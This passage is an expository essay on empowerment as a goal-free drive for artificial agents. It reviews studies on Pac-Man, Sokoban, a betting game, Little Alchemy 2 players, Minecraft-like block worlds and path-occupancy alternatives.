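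Anthony set $n=1$, so the player chose one bet for each starting balance from 1 to 15. With $m=2$, 9 of the 15 bets were optimal, only one more than if the player had always bet everything, which is optimal for balances from 1 to 8. The player bet everything at most balances. One of its mistakes was at a balance of 12, where betting everything cuts the chance of success from 0.64 to 0.4.

With $m=3$, all 15 bets matched bold play. Unlike in the three-box test, all 100 runs at each setting gave identical results. The player was choosing only one bet, so the random grouping had no separate strategies to divide differently.

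This is the closest match to a proven optimum in any of the three games, but Anthony had built the goal into the world by making one state unusually empowering. The player found the best way to reach that state, but it did not discover for itself that 16 units were worth having. In *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, Catenacci Volpi and Polani later set out to combine empowerment with task-oriented behavior more generally.

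With a target of 16, bold play never needs more than four bets. From 1 unit, for example, the gambler wins by doubling to 2, 4, 8 and 16. Setting $n=1$ and $m=3$ lets the player look four bets ahead, while $m=2$ allows only three. The shorter horizon can't fully explain the player's errors with $m=2$, because the best play from 12 takes at most two bets and the player still got it wrong. Anthony reports only these two values of $m$ and this one target, so it's unknown whether the policy would stay optimal with a longer forecast, or how far ahead the player would have to look if the target were 100.

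## Can empowerment serve as a drive without goals?

Anthony and colleagues open their 2014 paper with a maxim from the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster: "Act always so as to increase the number of choices." They present their method only as a "proto-heuristic", which a player might use by itself or as a starting point while working out rules for the particular game. They didn't build such rules or try to beat the best game programs. Anthony's thesis likewise gives performance, in both speed and results, lower priority than keeping the method general and working within biologically inspired constraints.

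Even the modest claim needs defending. Most methods choose actions by the reward they are likely to bring, so it is odd that a player could choose well while knowing nothing about the goal. Anthony and colleagues' answer rests on four premises, though they don't set them out as a list:

1. The rules of a game already encode part of its aim.
2. The choices that empowerment favors match human intuition.
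3. The method is generic, so it carries over from one game to another.
4. Seeking control is enough to keep a player active.

The first three are explicit in the paper. The fourth is implicit in the idea of "self-motivation", and the researchers themselves partly disown it.

### Aims in the rules

Pac-Man is their example for the first premise, since a player that protects its future control also tries to stay alive. They argue that survival is a natural aim in any single-player game, because the player has to be alive to do anything it may need to do later.

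This depends on how the game handles capture. If the game returned a caught player to its starting point, capture might reduce the player's control only slightly or not at all, however many points the player lost. The pellets that the researchers removed would have caused a different problem. If the state includes which pellets are left, a route over an uneaten pellet and a route around it lead to different states, even if both end in the same cell. Uneaten pellets nearby therefore add to the player's empowerment. Eating them removes those options, but the player has to eat them to complete a level of Pac-Man.

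The conflict is easy to calculate in Sokoban. In one closed 3 × 3 room, a single box starts in the middle of the top row, with the player to its right and the storage square in the top-left corner. The player can only push the box left or right along the wall, and either push leaves it permanently stuck in a corner. Within eight moves, the box can be in any of the three top cells and the player in any of the other eight cells, which gives 24 reachable states, or 4.58 bits. Pushing the box left wins the level but leaves only eight states, or 3 bits. Looking further ahead doesn't help, because the box can never be freed. The preference for more reachable states that led the player to rescue trapped boxes would therefore stop it from winning here.

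Empowerment, however, is meant to prepare a player for a goal it doesn't have yet. If the storage square is equally likely to be in either top corner, a player that has already pushed the box left can win only half the time. A player that waits can win every time, provided waiting carries no penalty. So the player should refuse to push until it learns where the square is, and then push.

The player needs a way to switch from the default to the goal. Anthony and colleagues didn't test one in 2014, but the "paradise" state in Anthony's betting game shows that a designer can build a goal into the world by making it empowering. Ordinary Sokoban is similar because finishing a level opens the next. A player whose model included the next level might make the winning push to reach the new states.

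But this works only because the horizon is limited. In a deterministic game, anything a player can reach after a move was already reachable before it. With an unlimited horizon, a move could therefore never increase the number of reachable states. Moving to the next level would only make the current one unreachable. With a limited horizon, the player has a reason to move forward, because doing so brings distant states within range.

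### The appeal to human intuition

Anthony and colleagues did not test any people. Besides their guess about the blocked doorway, they offer only "anecdotal evidence" that people who try the Pac-Man game soon assume the goal is to survive.

The best later evidence comes from *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023), a much larger study that analyzed 29,493 people playing Little Alchemy 2 online. Players start with earth, fire, water and air, and try to make new elements by combining two at a time, such as fire and earth to make lava. The game has 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. Players receive no outside reward. They made about 4.7 million attempts, an average of 158 each, and ended with an average of 51 elements.

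The researchers defined an element's empowerment as the number of different elements it can produce when combined with any other. "Human" scores 83 and "alien" scores 1. Players don't know these numbers, so the researchers trained neural networks on word meanings and parts of the game's recipe list to predict which combinations would work and what they would make. They then compared each combination a player chose with a random one the player could have tried.

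Players preferred combinations with higher predicted empowerment (regression coefficient 0.38). They also preferred elements they had used less often (0.22), which the researchers interpret as exploring to reduce uncertainty. Players who had recently made empowering elements were more likely to keep playing, while recent successes in general made them slightly more likely to stop.

An alternative explanation is that players just want their combinations to work. Failed combinations produce nothing and so have no empowerment, which makes the two explanations overlap heavily. Brändle and colleagues acknowledge that a model based only on expected success also fits players' choices well. To separate the explanations, they compared successful choices only with other successful combinations, and failures with failures. Players still preferred empowerment, but the coefficient was only 0.08. This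 test used the game's true recipes, so the comparison with 0.38 is rough. A second test, which controlled for predicted success, gave 0.12. Empowerment probably influences what people choose, but much of the headline effect may come from wanting to succeed. The researchers also note that players may set themselves goals, such as making a solar cell, which could explain some of the same choices.

They also ran two smaller versions of the game online, paying people for each new element. Tiny Alchemy kept the familiar names and pictures. Tiny Pixels had the same recipes but scrambled the pictures and used made-up names.

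| | Tiny Alchemy | Tiny Pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 97 | 98 |
| Average attempts | 466 | 159 |
| Average elements found | 89 | 28 |
| Preference for empowerment | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Preference for less-used elements | 0.09 | 0.09 |

People's preference for empowerment disappeared when the game lacked familiar meanings. This fits the theory fairly well, since nobody can seek control without some idea of what their actions will do. It also narrows the claim about intuition, because people seem to bring this preference to a new game only when they can guess how it works.

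Little Alchemy 2 does not address the corner problem, because players keep every element they make and never have to give up one option to get another. The researchers' measure also differs from Klyubin's. It counts what an element could make with any element in the game, including those the player doesn't have yet, while Klyubin's counts only what the player could bring about from its present position.

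Other studies suggest that the result isn't limited to one game. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* cites Melnikoff and colleagues, who found that adults maximized empowerment and linked it to "flow", the feeling of effortless mastery, and Yiu and colleagues, who found that children and adults used empowerment to help work out what causes what. None of these studies compared people's choices with those of the soft-horizon player in Sokoban or Pac-Man, so the 2014 paper's specific claims remain untested.

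### One formula, many worlds

Anthony and colleagues stress that they didn't tailor their algorithm to either game. A more demanding test is to keep the program the same and change the player's body. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) does this in a small block world modelled on Minecraft.

The world was 3 × 3 × 8 blocks, with earth in the lower five layers. The agent could pick up, place and destroy blocks. One version of the agent could climb one-block steps, a second couldn't climb, and a third could fly. Each turn, the agent used 1,000 random 15-step sequences to estimate the empowerment of the position each action would lead to, then took the action with the highest estimate.

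After 1,000 turns, it was usually clear from the landscape which type of agent had been acting on it. The climber dug down and used the earth to build staircases. The flyer, for which blocks were only obstacles, cleared the middle of the world and destroyed what it dug up. The agent that couldn't climb usually left everything alone, because it could never get out of a hole. Without being told to build or dig, the climber and the flyer each produced a world that suited its own body better than the other's.

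This is good evidence that one rule can produce sensible behavior in different bodies, but Salge and colleagues made a choice that shaped the results. The agent counted only its own location when measuring which states it could reach, so a staircase was valuable because it gave the agent more places to reach. If the agent had also counted the arrangement of the blocks, every loose block within reach would have added to its empowerment, and it might have had less reason to build stairs. The researchers point out that designers can use this choice to steer an agent. In earlier work, agents that could sense how many others were nearby formed clusters, because staying together gave them more control over what they sensed.

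Anthony and colleagues suggest that the method transfers partly because of the games themselves. People may enjoy games whose moves suit the game's world, much as animals evolve actions that suit their surroundings. If so, the designer of a good game has already helped the method by choosing useful moves. This is plausible, but they offer it as a hypothesis, and tests on two games that people already enjoy can't show how the method would do in a badly designed one.

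The formula for empowerment applies to any game, but a method that needs a hand-written model of each game is also less generic. Later researchers have tried to remove this requirement. Salge and colleagues describe work in which agents learned a model of their local surroundings and used empowerment to control pendulums and a physical robot. In 2015, Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende published a way to estimate empowerment with neural networks instead of trying every action sequence. More recent methods learn skills from experience, and one by Song and colleagues estimates the influence of language-model agents from records of their behavior.

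These advances support the claim that empowerment is a general quantity, since researchers can now estimate it even where nobody could list all the states. They are weaker evidence that it works as a drive. Song and colleagues, for instance, measured empowerment in agents that already had tasks, and didn't use it to give them something to do. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) also points out that many versions of empowerment exist and that it remains unclear how well it works as a general motivation. Success with one version therefore isn't necessarily evidence for another.

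### Staying active

Empowerment can also discourage the exploration an agent needs to learn its model. Suppose a player has four moves in a new room and knows that they lead to four different cells, but not which move leads where. For every move, it predicts each cell with probability one quarter. $H(S)$ and $H(S|A)$ are then both 2 bits, so the room appears to offer no control. Its real empowerment may be 2 bits, but the player will stay away and never find out. Salge and colleagues note that an unexplored place can look truly random to the agent.

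A curious agent, which seeks novelty or information, would go into the room, but it can get stuck watching random events that it can't influence, which researchers call the "noisy TV problem". *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) contrasts such agents with ones that maximize control, which often take their model of the world as fixed. Curiosity and empowerment could complement each other. Anthony and colleagues stress that empowerment is not a model of exploration, and Salge and colleagues see it as one of several motivations that an agent might have.

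Even with a perfect model, an agent that has found the most empowered position nearby may have no reason to leave, but danger can keep it active. In one block-world test, Salge and colleagues put the climbing agent on the smaller side of a stream of lava. It usually picked up a block, placed it over the stream and crossed to the larger side, although it compared only positions one action away. Each step towards the bridge apparently raised its empowerment enough to lead to the next. In another test, lava slowly spread across the world. The agent survived every one of about 50 runs, usually by building an island, digging a cave or holding the lava back with a dam and trench.

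Once the danger had passed, the agent often had little left to do. Some agents stood on a one-block island and did nothing. In a typical run of the first experiment, which had no lava, the climber's empowerment rose until about turn 700, and the climber then stayed at the top of its staircase. The agent that couldn't climb settled from the start. Its score included the places it could reach by digging down, but it never dug, because it would have lost the option of being on top.

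Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, consider this tendency to settle a drawback of empowerment. They propose that an agent should instead try to take as many different paths through the future as it can. Their agent maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big[\alpha H(A|s_t)+\beta H(S'|s_t,A)\big].$$

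The first entropy measures how varied the agent's actions are, and the second measures how unpredictable their results are. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the importance of each, and $\gamma$ makes later steps count for less. This formula adds the second entropy when $\beta$ is positive, while empowerment subtracts it. More importantly here, empowerment measures what an agent could do, so an agent can have plenty of it while standing still, whereas the path formula counts only variety in what the agent will actually do.

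The researchers compared empowerment with path-seeking in a world of four rooms, each with food in a corner. The agent used energy with every step and died if it ran out. The empowerment agent, which looked five steps ahead, went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. The path-seeking agent stored up energy and visited all four rooms. When balancing a pole on a cart, the empowerment agent, now looking three steps ahead, kept the pole close to upright, while the path-seeking agent swung it from side to side within the permitted angle. *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* (Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz, 2023) likewise reports that empowered agents keep to a relatively small set of states and actions.

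Researchers who favor the path-seeking agent made the comparison, and they judged both agents by variety, which that agent maximizes. A player that only needs to survive may do well to stay near the safest position. The empowerment agent also followed the greedy rule, so the result doesn't directly apply to the soft-horizon method. The block-world study still supports the basic criticism, because Salge and colleagues found that random sampling errors helped their agent leave positions where it would otherwise have stayed idle. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that the only randomness in their empowerment agent's behavior came from imprecise estimates, and that better estimates made its behavior less varied. Some of the activity of empowered agents therefore comes from errors in the calculation, and a more accurate program could make them more passive.

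Seeking varied paths doesn't remove the need for a designer either. In open space, with no danger and no need for food, the path-seeking agent walks at random. Its behavior becomes interesting when it can starve or get caught. In a cat-and-mouse game, for example, the mouse often teased the cat and led it around an obstacle to leave the food unguarded, much like the Pac-Man player's kiting. Kiefer argues that such agents appear to have goals because the way the researchers divide the system into actions and states already implies a "survival instinct."
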